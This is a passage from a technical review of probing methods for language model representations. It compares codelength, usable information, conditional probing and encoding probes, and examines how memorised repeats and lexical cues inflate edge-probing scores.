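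They then switched to full dependency parsing, where the probe has to find the word that each word depends on. Here they measured a probe's complexity by how well it could memorise shuffled training labels. The English hypervolume was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. BERT also scored highest in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but in Marathi it was slightly behind fastText (0.25 against 0.27).

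This matters for edge probing because labelling a given dependency is one of its standard tasks. Measuring effort instead of accuracy can't reveal much if most labels can be predicted from the words alone. A frontier also shows a trade-off between accuracy and complexity that a single codelength doesn't show, though it depends just as much as the codelength on how one defines complexity.

### The best probe for each representation

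Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, think that researchers should stop asking how much linguistic structure a representation contains. They ask instead how much it helps a classifier learn the task, which they call its inductive bias. They treat the representation $R$ and the probe $P$ as a single model and score it by the evidence:

$$\max_{P} \; p(\pi \mid \tau, R, P)$$

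where $\pi$ are the labels and $\tau$ the texts. A probe that is too simple gives the true labels a low probability. One that is too flexible spreads its probability over many possible labellings and so also gives the true one little. With the same prior and probe, minus the logarithm of the evidence is the codelength that the variational code approximates. The main difference from Voita and Titov is that each representation gets the probe that suits it best, so an encoder doesn't lose because its information happens not to be linear.

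Immer and colleagues tested 28 tasks and never found random vectors ahead of pretrained ones. Linear probes were seldom the best choice for tasks on words and dependencies, and even they could overfit. BERT was best at labelling dependencies in all six languages. FastText was better than BERT for tense and for every word-level task in Turkish, probably because it builds its vectors from parts of words and Turkish expresses much of its grammar through suffixes.

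The evidence gives a sound way to choose a probe, but it scores what the encoder had learned and what the probe learned together, so it doesn't separate them. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) makes the related criticism that a single number from such methods can't test competing explanations of how a model's bias arises.

### How much data does a comparison need?

Zhu and colleagues studied reliability in terms of statistical power, the chance of detecting a difference that exists. They compared BERT with GloVe on predicting whether a sentence was in the past or present tense. A test set of 1,024 sentences was too small to detect BERT's advantage with the usual 80% power, but 4,096 test sentences, with 16,384 for training, were enough.

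They also estimate the required size from a small pilot study. The method takes half the difference between two probes' scores and uses a theorem from learning theory to calculate how many training examples would keep each score within that distance of its best possible value. For BERT and GloVe, the recommendations ranged from about 158,000 to 4.6 million examples, depending on the pilot sample. All of these were sufficient, but even the smallest was nearly ten times what the power analysis required, so the method is too cautious to be a practical guide.

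The online code's theoretical guarantee is weaker by a factor proportional to $n/t_1$, the size of the dataset divided by the size of the first block. That ratio is 1,000 with Voita and Titov's blocks. This is a worst case, and their rankings were stable where they tested several seeds, but it is still a reason for caution with small datasets. The relations task has 6,851 training examples, so the first probe in its online code is trained on about seven examples for 19 labels.

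### Codelength in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly use the online code, which needs only an ordinary probe and repeated training. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) recommends it for analysing fine-tuning, because a neural network's parameter count is a poor measure of its effective complexity.

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, applied codelength to explanations instead of internal vectors. These explanations give each word of a supplied text a score for how much it influenced a model's answer. A probe received the five highest scores and predicted whether the model had answered from the text or from memory. A shorter code, measured in bits per example, meant a more informative explanation. The researchers tested models with up to 7 billion parameters.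 They added codelength because their estimate of mutual information was prone to overfitting. The two measures showed similar trends.

Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, probed a small forecasting model for the frequency of a wave. Because codelength grows with the number of examples, they report the share of the uniform code that the probe saves:

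$$1 - \frac{L}{L_{\text{unif}}}$$

In the invented dataset, this would be 0.40 for the position vectors and 0.21 for the phrase vectors. They also ran a control with a random label for each example, but an online code can't compress such labels except by luck, because the probe has to predict each label before training on it.

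## What does it mean for information to be in a representation?

Control tasks and codelength both rely on a distinction between what an encoder represents and what a probe learns. Pimentel and colleagues reject this distinction in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They argue that if probing measures how much information a vector contains about a label, researchers should use the best probe they can train, however large. The argument is valid, but the amount of this information is the same for trained and untrained encoders, as long as neither loses any information about the sentence. Later work has mostly measured only the information that a particular kind of probe can use.

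### Why the vectors contain what the sentence contains

Entropy, written $H$, measures uncertainty. Two equally likely labels have an entropy of 1 bit, and four have 2 bits. In these terms, the mutual information between a label and a vector is

$$I(z;h) = H(z) - H(z \mid h)$$

By the data-processing inequality, the representation can't contain more information about the label than the sentence does, $I(z;h) \le I(z;x)$. This holds even though an encoder's weights contain a great deal of general knowledge about language, because mutual information measures how much a reader could learn about the label if they already knew the best way to predict it from any input. The encoder's general knowledge would not help such a reader.

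The two sides are equal if the encoder is lossless, meaning that one could in principle work out the sentence from its vectors. Pimentel and colleagues assume that no two tokens in different sentences or positions ever get exactly the same vector. They consider this a mild assumption, because sentences can be listed one by one and the possible vectors can't, so an exact coincidence is vanishingly unlikely. The encoder $f$ then has an inverse, and applying the inequality twice gives

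$$I(z;x) \ge I(z;f(x)) \ge I(z;f^{-1}(f(x))) = I(z;x)$$

The first and last terms are identical, so all of them must be equal.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in left-to-right transformers, different prompts have different vectors at their last token. The result holds with probability one if the starting weights are random, the network's components are smooth functions, and training takes a finite number of ordinary gradient steps. They also compared 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two with the same vector. Their algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error from the vectors at every position in one layer of GPT-2.

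The theorem doesn't cover BERT. It also concerns the text up to a given token, so in a left-to-right model the vectors for two spans preserve all of the text up to the end of the later span and none of the text after it. An edge probe can then recover at most the information in that part of the sentence.

The theorem also applies to untrained models. A transformer with random weights contains as much information about semantic roles as the same transformer after training, so mutual information can't show what training achieved.

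### Why the best probe gives the best estimate

Nobody knows the true probabilities of the labels given a vector, so researchers have to estimate $H(z \mid h)$ with a probe. The probe's average cost in bits, its cross-entropy $H_q(z \mid h)$, is the true uncertainty plus a penalty for the probe's mistakes:

$$H_q(z \mid h) = H(z \mid h) + \mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\right]$$

Here $p$ is the true distribution over labels and $q$ is the probe's. The penalty is never negative, so

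$$I(z;h) \ge H(z) - H_q(z \mid h)$$

Suppose the labels have an entropy of 2 bits, and on new data a linear probe has a cross-entropy of 0.9 bits and an MLP has one of 0.6 bits. The linear probe's result shows that the vectors contain at least 1.1 bits about the label, and the MLP's shows at least 1.4. The MLP's estimate is closer to the truth, regardless of the MLP's size.

Hewitt and Liang ask whether a representation encodes structure or the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a "false dichotomy", because learning the task is how one estimates the information in the representation. They also object to choosing probes by selectivity, which penalises memorisation, because people memorise too, for example when they learn words.

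These conclusions follow if researchers want to know the mutual information. But if an encoder is lossless, they already know that its vectors contain exactly as much information about the labels as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that, under their definition, looking for syntax in contextual vectors makes no sense. A perfect probe would measure how far English sentences determine their labels, but researchers would learn nothing about the encoder from it.

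### How much does context add to the word?

They therefore compare each vector with a reduced version of itself. A control function $c$ removes part of the information in $h$. In their experiments it recovers the word from the contextual vector and replaces it with a fixed vector for that word, which removes the context. The gain is

$$\mathcal{G} = I(z;h) - I(z;c(h)) = H(z \mid c(h)) - H(z \mid h)$$

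To estimate it, they trained MLP probes on multilingual BERT and on fixed fastText vectors in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes of different sizes and kept the one that did best on validation data. The probe for dependency labels received the vectors of a word and of the word it depends on, as in edge probing. The table shows the estimates for five of the languages, in bits.

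| Language | Parts of speech: entropy | Left with BERT | Left with fastText | Gain | Dependencies: entropy | Left with BERT | Left with fastText | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 4.17 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Urdu | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 3.83 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 4.42 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
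| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.05 |

BERT had a positive gain over the fastText baseline on dependencies in all eleven languages, but on parts of speech in only five. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at most 12% more information about syntax than the baseline. That figure is the English gain of 0.55 bits divided by the labels' total entropy of 4.48 bits. FastText, which represents words without their context, leaves 1.00 bit of that entropy unexplained, so one could equally say that BERT removes 55% of the remaining uncertainty. Accuracy was 91% with BERT and 78% with fastText.

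The negative gains are more revealing. A true gain can't be below zero, because the contextual vector still identifies the word. The estimate differs from the true gain by the difference between the two probes' penalties, and *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) notes that this error is small when the two probes fit their data about equally well. In Turkish, with about 38,000 training words, the probe on BERT evidently fell further short of the best possible predictions than the probe on fastText did. So even an experiment designed to measure total information partly measured how easily a probe could learn from each kind of vector. Pimentel and colleagues recognise this and call for a formal definition of ease of extraction, but don't attempt one.

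### Information that a probe can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) offers such a definition. Its motivating example is an encrypted message. The message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the decrypted text, but a reader without the key can use only the decrypted text.

They begin by choosing a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Each predictor $f$ turns a vector into probabilities for the labels. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average cost that any member of the family can reach or approach:

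$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(z \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[h](z)\right]$$

Usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the reduction relative to predicting without the vector:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(z \mid h)$$

The family $\mathcal{V}$ has to include predictors that ignore their input, so that usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information, so Pimentel and colleagues' measure is the special case with no limit on the probe. For any narrower family, the data-processing inequality can fail, so computation can create usable information, as one would hope an encoder does.

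For example, let $a$ be 1 if a subject is plural, let $b$ be 1 if its verb is plural, and let the label be 1 if they disagree, so the label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of $a$ and $b$. The vector is $(a, b)$, and all four combinations are equally common.

| $a$ | $b$ | Label | Linear score | $h_1 = \max(0, a+b)$ | $h_2 = \max(0, a+b-1)$ | $h_1 - 2h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $c$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
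| 0 | 1 | 1 | $v + c$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | $u + c$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | $u + v + c$ | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The two bits determine the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear probe has the same difficulty here as with coreference pairs. The two middle rows need high scores and the other two need low ones, but both pairs of scores add up to $u + v + 2c$. The probe does best by setting $u$, $v$ and $c$ to zero, which gives both labels a probability of 0.5 on every row. Because the loss is convex, any other choice raises it on some rows by more than it lowers it on the rest. The remaining uncertainty is 1 bit, so the usable information is 0.

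An MLP with the two hidden units in the table can compute $10(h_1 - 2h_2) - 5$, which is 5 when the label is 1 and −5 when it is 0. Each label then takes about 0.01 bits to encode, and larger weights bring this number arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information for this family is 1 bit. If an encoder added a third entry containing the label, the usable information for a linear probe would also rise from 0 to 1 bit, while the mutual information would stay the same.

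In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) ran this test with the two bits embedded in vectors of 64 numbers. A linear probe was right 50.1% of the time, and a quadratic probe, which can multiply entries together, was right 100% of the time. They then tested real subject-verb agreement in three Pythia language models with 70 to 410 million parameters. Their classifiers used the scores that 30 simple probes gave each of the two words. A linear classifier reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.76, and one built around a product of two linear functions reached 0.90 to 0.96.

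A full quadratic classifier scored only 0.82 to 0.87, although its family includes that product. In theory a larger family never has less usable information, but this classifier overfitted, with near-perfect scores on its training data. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) similarly reports that an MLP did worse than a linear classifier on sparse word-count vectors. The definition refers to the best member of a family, and training on limited data may not find it. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ examples but is looser for more complex families.

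### Conditional probing

Usable information still includes whatever can be predicted from the words without context. Researchers usually correct for this by subtracting the score of a lexical baseline, but this can hide what the encoder adds. Suppose there are four equally likely labels, so the entropy is 2 bits. The word vector $b$ halves the possibilities in one way, and the contextual vector $h$ halves them in another. Each provides 1 bit, so subtraction gives a gain of zero, even though the two together identify the label.

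Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on the baseline and another on the baseline joined to the contextual vector. The difference in cross-entropy estimates

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to z \mid b) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(z \mid b) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(z \mid b, h)$$

In the example, the full entropy is 2 bits. The word vector alone leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, and the word vector and contextual vector together leave 0, so the contextual vector adds 1 bit. This measure does not penalize the encoder for discarding information that the word vector already provides.

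Conditional probing helps explain why ELMo's first contextual layer is more accurate on parts of speech but its second is more selective, a difference Hewitt and Liang attributed to word identity. With linear probes and plain subtraction, the first layer provided 0.20 bits more than the word layer, and the second provided 0.16 more. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the first layer's lead. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information that was missing from the word layer remained usable deep into the network, and only the information already in the word layer faded. Conditioning did not change the pattern for named entities or sentiment.

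Hewitt and colleagues tested single words and whole sentences, but the method carries over to pairs of spans. The baseline is then the pair of word vectors $(b^{(1)}, b^{(2)})$, and the question is how much the contextual vectors $(r^{(1)}, r^{(2)})$ add:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(L \mid b^{(1)}, b^{(2)}) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(L \mid b^{(1)}, b^{(2)}, r^{(1)}, r^{(2)})$$

The words "eat" and "ice cream" determine the role, so the contextual vectors can add no information about it. For "pushed" and "Mary", suppose that Mary does the pushing half the time. The words then leave 1 bit of uncertainty, which a good encoder removes. If 80% of the edges in a dataset are like the first pair and 20% are like the second, even a perfect encoder adds only 0.2 bits per edge on average. A probe on its vectors would be 100% accurate, compared with 90% for the words alone.

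Tenney and colleagues came close to conditional probing in 2019. One version of their edge probe joined the encoder's top layer to the context-free word vector. Subtracting the lexical baseline's score from that version's score gives the same measure as a conditional probe, but in different units.

The result still depends on the probe family. In the XOR example, let the baseline be $(a, b)$ and the contextual vector be the answer. With linear probes, the contextual vector adds a full bit, even though the baseline already determines the answer. The same could happen with semantic roles, because a linear probe can't combine "eat" with "ice cream", and the measured gain from context would include the encoder's combination of the two. To isolate what the rest of the sentence contributes, the probe family should be able to combine the two words, which requires at least one hidden layer.

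### Reconstructing the vectors from linguistic features

Mutual information is symmetric, so a vector contains as much information about a label as the label does about the vector. Usable information has a direction, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) emphasises. In *Beyond Decodability*, published in May 2026, Shen, Bentum and colleagues study the opposite direction. Their encoding probe takes linguistic features as input and tries to reconstruct the model's vectors. It is a ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and its error is the unexplained variance:

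$$\text{UV} = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2$$

The unexplained share of the variance is 0 if the reconstruction is perfect and 1 if it is no better than using the average vector. The method then removes a group of features, refits the regression and measures how much the unexplained variance rises. The rise shows what that group contributes beyond the others, so the method controls for correlated features such as a word and its part of speech.

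For BERT, the syntactic features included parts of speech, dependency labels and depth in the parse tree, and fastText vectors represented the words. Removing either group made the reconstruction worse at every layer, so syntax wasn't just a by-product of word identity. Removing the words had the larger effect, but this comparison is weak because the fastText vectors have 100 dimensions, and a richer description can explain more. In a test on a speech model, cutting them to 25 dimensions reduced the words' measured contribution to about 57% of its original size.

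In speech models, the two directions can give very different results. Ordinary probes on wav2vec2 identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer and averaged over classes. Yet speech sounds contributed more than speaker identity to the reconstruction. After the researchers trained a copy of the model to identify speakers, probes could still detect speech sounds in its top layers, but removing speech sounds from the features barely affected the reconstruction.

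The size of a feature's contribution doesn't necessarily show how important the feature is to the model. For example, a vector could have two independent entries, one for the word with a variance of 99 and one for the role with a variance of 1. An ordinary probe would recover the role perfectly, but leaving the role out of the encoding probe would raise the unexplained fraction of the variance by only 0.01. Yet the next layer could depend entirely on the role entry. The encoding probe also misses non-linear patterns and any feature that the researchers didn't include. The features tested described single words, not relations between two phrases, so the results don't settle anything about semantic roles or coreference.

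### Simple or powerful probes?

Much of the disagreement disappears once researchers state their question exactly. They don't need a probe to find out whether a lossless encoder's vectors contain information about a label, because the answer depends only on the sentence. A powerful probe is useful when the representation may have lost information, as when it is an average of all the word vectors in a sentence. If such a probe fails with plenty of data, the information is probably missing. A linear probe's failure is much weaker evidence of that, as Lee and colleagues point out.

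A claim about how accessible information is must specify the limits on the probe. Hewitt and colleagues treat the probe family as a hypothesis about the form in which the encoder stores a property. A result for linear probes and a result for MLPs can both be true, since they address different questions. Limits also matter when matching a network's internal states to the steps of an algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complex, then under mild conditions any algorithm matches any network. In the paper's experiments, the matches were nearly perfect even for networks with random weights.

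Some choices of probe family are less arbitrary than others. Lee and Kondor argue that a probe's result shouldn't depend on the coordinates in which a network stores its vectors. They prove that if the family must also be a finite-dimensional linear space, it consists of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes correspond to degree one and quadratic probes to degree two.

In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) choose the probe family to match the model. They give the probe the same design as one of the model's components to find out what that component could extract. Their probe had the form of a transformer's attention head and predicted the dependency tree of a whole sentence. English trees contained an estimated 31.2 bits of information, and the probe could extract up to 28.0 of them from BERT but far less from an untrained network.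 However, none of BERT's actual attention heads produced weights that closely resembled syntax trees, so the experiment doesn't show whether the heads use the syntactic information they could extract.

Neither usable information nor conditional probing fully removes the probe's own learning from the score. Both measure how well the best probe in a family predicts the labels, but unlike codelength, they don't account for how many examples are needed to find that probe. A high edge probing score therefore supports the claim that networks with one hidden layer can predict the label from these vectors, which is a claim about both the networks and the vectors. To attribute the result to the encoder's training, researchers still have to run the same family of probes on word vectors and on an untrained encoder. In that comparison, the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues rejected becomes a difference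 between representations under a fixed probe.

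## How much of the score comes from the test data?

A comparison between a trained and an untrained encoder also depends on the test examples. If most of them repeat items from the training data, a probe can answer by recognising the words, even if the encoder has learned nothing about grammar. Ray Choudhury and Kalra looked for such repeats in 17 edge probing datasets covering 10 tasks. They conclude that biases in the data largely explain why probes on untrained encoders have often scored nearly as well as probes on trained ones. Their tables support this much better for tagging than for pairs of spans.

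### Answering from memory

The study defines three heuristics, which are lookup tables that use no vectors. For example, "Disney" might occur five times in the training data for named entities, always as an organisation, and "Jordan" eight times, six as a person and two as a place.

- The exact heuristic (Mem-Exact) covers test items that occur in the training data with only one label. It labels "Disney" an organisation.
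- The frequency heuristic (Mem-Freq) uses the distribution of an item's training labels. It labels "Jordan" a person with a probability of 0.75.
- The uniform heuristic (Mem-Uniform), meant as a baseline, ignores the counts. It gives "person" and "place" a probability of 0.5 each, if only the labels seen with "Jordan" are allowed.

In a span-pair task, the whole pair, such as "hired" and "Maria", has to recur. The table gives the paper's figures for the percentage of test items each heuristic solves.

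| Dataset | Exact | Frequency | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (OntoNotes) | 98.06 | 65.40 | 35.26 |
| Named entities (OntoNotes) | 70.53 | 23.40 | 55.58 |
| Constituents | 45.00 | 17.79 | 33.57 |
| Dependencies (English Web Treebank) | 37.98 | 4.56 | 34.30 |
| Coreference (OntoNotes) | 36.55 | 16.64 | 26.51 |
| Semantic roles | 32.07 | 6.98 | 26.76 |
| Coreference (Winograd) | 28.98 | 0.21 | 15.81 |
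| Proto-roles (SPR1) | 5.20 | 0.47 | 4.55 |
| Relations | 3.35 | 0.11 | 3.30 |

These figures don't fit the definitions. For parts of speech, the exact and frequency shares add up to 163%, so they can't describe separate groups of words. If the frequency heuristic also covered words with a single label, it would solve at least as many items as the exact one, but its share is lower. The exact share of 98% is also implausibly high for a lookup table, since choosing each word's most frequent tag was right only 89.9% of the time in Zhang and Bowman's tagging experiment. The exact column may instead count test items that occurred in training with the same label, even if they also occurred with other labels. It would then be an upper limit on what memorization could achieve.

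On either reading, most span-pair tasks contain far less repetition than tagging, because two phrases rarely recur together.

### Removing the repeated items

To find out whether probes rely on repeats, Ray Choudhury and Kalra trained them on the full training data and tested them twice, once on all the test items and once on only those that a heuristic couldn't solve. They used the top layer of BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, with trained and with random weights. The probe was either linear or an MLP with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. They report the relative loss of accuracy:

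$$\text{drop} = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{all}} - \text{acc}_{\text{filtered}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{all}}}$$

With the exact filter, scores fell more for random encoders than for trained ones on 11 of the 17 datasets. The exceptions were relations, the Winograd pronouns, both proto-role datasets, and both datasets for predicting whether a dependency links two words. The filter removes very little from the relation and proto-role data, so those scores could hardly have changed.

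Relative losses make it hard to see how far apart the encoders were to begin with, so the next table shows accuracies for BERT with the MLP probe. The accuracies on all items are calculated from the filtered accuracies and the reported drops.

| Dataset | Trained: all | Trained: filtered | Random: all | Random: filtered | Gap: all | Gap: filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (OntoNotes) | 97.3 | 83.0 | 79.9 | 28.0 | 17.4 | 55.0 |
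| Named entities (OntoNotes) | 89.3 | 84.6 | 59.7 | 38.5 | 29.6 | 46.0 |
| Constituents | 79.0 | 70.6 | 60.4 | 49.0 | 18.6 | 21.6 |
| Dependency labels (English Web Treebank) | 86.4 | 80.6 | 58.1 | 42.4 | 28.3 | 38.1 |
| Dependency links (Penn Treebank) | 90.1 | 86.7 | 82.2 | 80.1 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Semantic roles | 84.6 | 80.3 | 59.8 | 51.1 | 24.8 | 29.2 |
| Relations | 65.5 | 65.0 | 26.1 | 26.0 | 39.5 | 39.0 |

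For parts of speech, removing repeats more than triples the gap. This is good evidence that the probe on random BERT depended on familiar words. However, the filter leaves only about 2% of the test tokens (some 4,100). These are mostly new words or words with unusual tags, so the filtered score is a poor guide to performance on ordinary text.

For semantic roles, removing the repeated edges widens the gap between the trained and random encoders by only 4 points. The trained encoder was already 25 points ahead on the full test set. The random encoder's accuracy works out at about 78% on the repeated edges and 51% on the others.

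Random encoders came closer to trained ones in other studies. Voita and Titov's random ELMo came within 8 points of the trained one on semantic roles, but it kept the trained word vectors, whereas Ray Choudhury and Kalra randomised the whole network. Ray Choudhury and Kalra attribute their larger gaps to the cleaned data, but their weaker baseline probably accounts for most of the difference between the two studies in span-pair tasks.

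Dependency links are a clear counterexample to that conclusion. The exact heuristic covers 68% of these test pairs, yet removing the covered pairs lowered random BERT's accuracy by only about 2 points, to 80%. Judging by the size of the datasets, about half of the pairs are linked, so guessing would score around 50%. Something other than repetition must explain most of this success. One candidate is distance, since linked words tend to be close together and even a random transformer receives information about each token's position.

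Removing the items that the uniform heuristic solves can also lower accuracy, so the heuristic isn't the harmless baseline it was meant to be. The paper says accuracy rises without these items, but for semantic roles with the MLP, random BERT lost 9.9% of its accuracy, compared with 14.6% under the exact filter. The two filters remove many of the same items because guessing among an item's known labels always succeeds when there is only one.

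Biased data and the probe's own learning can raise the score together, because repeated items help only a probe that can memorise them. Control tasks measure this ability to memorise. Filtering the test set leaves the repeats in the training data, where the probe can still learn from them to rely on specific words.

The probe's design also limits what the span-pair results can show. It averages the two spans, which discards their order. This may be one reason trained BERT reached only 65.5% on relations, while Voita and Titov got 75.2% from the older ELMo.

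### Why coreference scores rose

Results on OntoNotes coreference differed from those on the other datasets. With linear probes, accuracy rose after the exact filter, by 2.9% for trained BERT and 7.4% for random BERT. With the MLP, accuracy fell by less than 1% for both.

The balance of labels probably explains the rise. In the full test set, 78.33% of the pairs don't corefer. If the filter reduced the share of coreferent pairs from 22% to 16%, the accuracy of a probe that always answered "no" would rise from 78% to 84%, a relative increase of 7.4%. So the rise doesn't necessarily mean that the probe is better at new pairs.

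Ray Choudhury and Kalra resampled the data to give both labels equal weight. As they had expected, scores fell more with random encoders than with trained ones. Coreference counts towards their 11 datasets only because of this correction. On the balanced data, the MLP scored 85.9% with trained BERT and 73.1% with random BERT. Accuracy with the random encoder is still far above 50%, and the words themselves are an obvious source of help. For example, "Maria" can corefer with "she" but normally not with "his".

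### Does clean data make codelength unnecessary?

Ray Choudhury and Kalra also question whether large datasets need description-length probes. They didn't run one, and instead argue from a standard approximation for the part of the codelength that pays for the model:

$$K \approx \frac{p}{2} \log_2 n$$

Here $p$ is the number of parameters and $n$ is the number of examples. Both are the same whether the encoder is trained or random, so the term for the probe itself should cancel out when the two are compared. The comparison would then depend only on how well each probe fits the labels, which its ordinary loss already measures.

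The approximation is poor at these sizes. A linear probe for 66 roles on averaged BERT-base vectors has 50,754 parameters. With 598,983 training edges, the formula gives about 487,000 bits for the probe alone. Voita and Titov's entire online code for semantic roles on trained ELMo was only 212,000 bits long, even though their probe also had hidden layers. The formula assumes far more examples per parameter, and the MLP in this study has more parameters than there are training edges.

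Voita and Titov's variational probes shrank to similar sizes on trained and random ELMo, which gives some support to the claim that the probe's description length cancels out. But their online codelength also reflects how quickly a probe learns, which neither the approximation nor a final accuracy measures.

### Cues that remain in new items

A test item can be new to the probe but still easy because it resembles a training item. For example, if the pair "eat" and "the ice cream" occurred in training, the exact filter still treats "eat" and "strawberry ice cream" as new. Such near-repeats help explain how Tenney and colleagues' lexical baseline could score 73.6 on core roles even though exact repeats cover only about a third of the role data.

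Coreference has its own cues. Two mentions of "Ortega" in the same sentence probably refer to the same person, even if the name never occurred in training. A probe with a hidden layer could learn to compare the mentions' vectors and predict coreference when they are similar. It might also estimate the distance between the mentions, because BERT adds position information to its word vectors. String match and distance have long been standard features in coreference systems, so a classifier that receives only these two features would be a useful baseline for an edge probe.

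Moosavi and Strube (2017), in *Lexical Features in Coreference Resolution*, showed how strongly a full coreference system could depend on familiar words. They analysed deep-coref, a leading neural system at the time, on the same OntoNotes texts. It linked 49 pairs of common-noun phrases whose main words differed, which seems to require knowledge of meaning. Of these pairs, 44 had occurred in training, and the system was wrong about the other 5. When they left the Bible texts out of training, its score on those texts fell from 71.0 to 57.6, just above the 56.9 of a rule-based system. The effect may differ in size for edge probes, which work on given pairs within one sentence, but they use the same annotation.

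Neighbouring words are a subtler cue, because a probe can recover them from a contextual vector without receiving them directly. In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) trained probes to identify nearby words from a single BERT vector, choosing from 8,282 words. At the best layer, the probes identified the next word 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2%. For words three positions away, accuracy was 14.7%, compared with about 6% from the context-free layer.

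This matters for semantic roles. If the vector for "Maria" in "Maria was hired by Disney" reveals that "was hired" comes next, the probe can learn from the annotation that a phrase in front of "was hired" is the one affected. The probe would then have learned the grammar itself, using the words supplied by the encoder. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis, and argue that the usual baselines can't rule it out. Word vectors and random labels don't test it, and a random encoder may preserve the neighbouring words in a form that is harder to use. Zhang and Bowman's neighbouring-word test counts against the hypothesis for recurrent networks, since trained networks were better than random ones for tagging but worse for identifying neighbours.

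Kunz and Kuhlmann also limited the training data, expecting a well-encoded structure to need few examples. But BERT's context-free layer beat layer 6 at labelling dependencies with up to 1,024 examples. Small samples seem to favour simple word cues, such as "the" marking a determiner. When they joined each of ELMo's word vectors to a copy of itself, which adds no information, the result beat ELMo's first contextual layer for part of the training. A learning curve can therefore depend on the length of the vectors as well as their content.

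### What controlled sentences reveal

Surface cues also affect probes on larger models. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested structural probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. These probes recover a sentence's dependency tree from distances between vectors. The researchers also tested a version that predicts the direction and type of each link. On ordinary text, accuracy fell as linked words got further apart and as links got deeper in the tree. The predictability of the words made little difference.

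They then generated 80,000 sentences to vary these properties separately. Adding adverbs between the subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points once the two words were three positions apart. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the probe tended to link "moves" to "cat" as well as "mouse", and got the tree wrong. It made more errors when both nouns agreed with the verb in number.

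Diego-Simón and colleagues note that the probes were trained mostly on links between adjacent words, so they may have learned to favour those links. The models could also represent distant links poorly, or in a form that a linear probe can't recover. The probes must use more than distance, though, because they did far better than a baseline based on word distance. An edge probe that labels a given pair doesn't have to choose between "mouse" and "cat", but one that decides whether two words are linked could make the same mistake.

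Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed the help that probes get from word meanings. They replaced words in the test sentences with invented ones that had the right grammatical endings, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", and left the structure unchanged. One type of probe recovered 15.4 percentage points fewer links on average across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, although BERT still beat a baseline of fixed word vectors with position information by 20.4 points. With a structural probe, BERT's lead over a baseline that ignores the words shrank by 53%, and GPT-2 did slightly worse than a baseline that links each word to the next.

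These results suggest that the probes relied partly on meaning. They don't show how much, because invented words are also unfamiliar to the encoder and may disrupt its processing. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell would have preferred to train the probes on sentences with invented words too, but didn't have enough of those words.

### Splits without shared words or pairs

A stricter test uses different words in the training and test data. For single words, each word type goes in one set or the other, so if "Disney" is in the test data, the probe never trains on it. The word may have been in the encoder's pretraining data, but that is fine because the split is meant to stop the probe from memorising the word's label.

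There are two ways to do this for pairs. The first requires only that each test pair is new. "Hired" and "Maria" may then both occur in training, just not together, so a probe can still use the fact that "Maria" is usually the one acting. The second divides the vocabulary between training and test and keeps only pairs whose words are both on the same side. This discards much more data. If the test side has 20% of all word occurrences and words combine independently, 64% of the pairs go into training, 4% go into the test set, and 32% are lost. Common words such as "of" and "was" occur with almost everything, so it makes sense to divide only the main content words.

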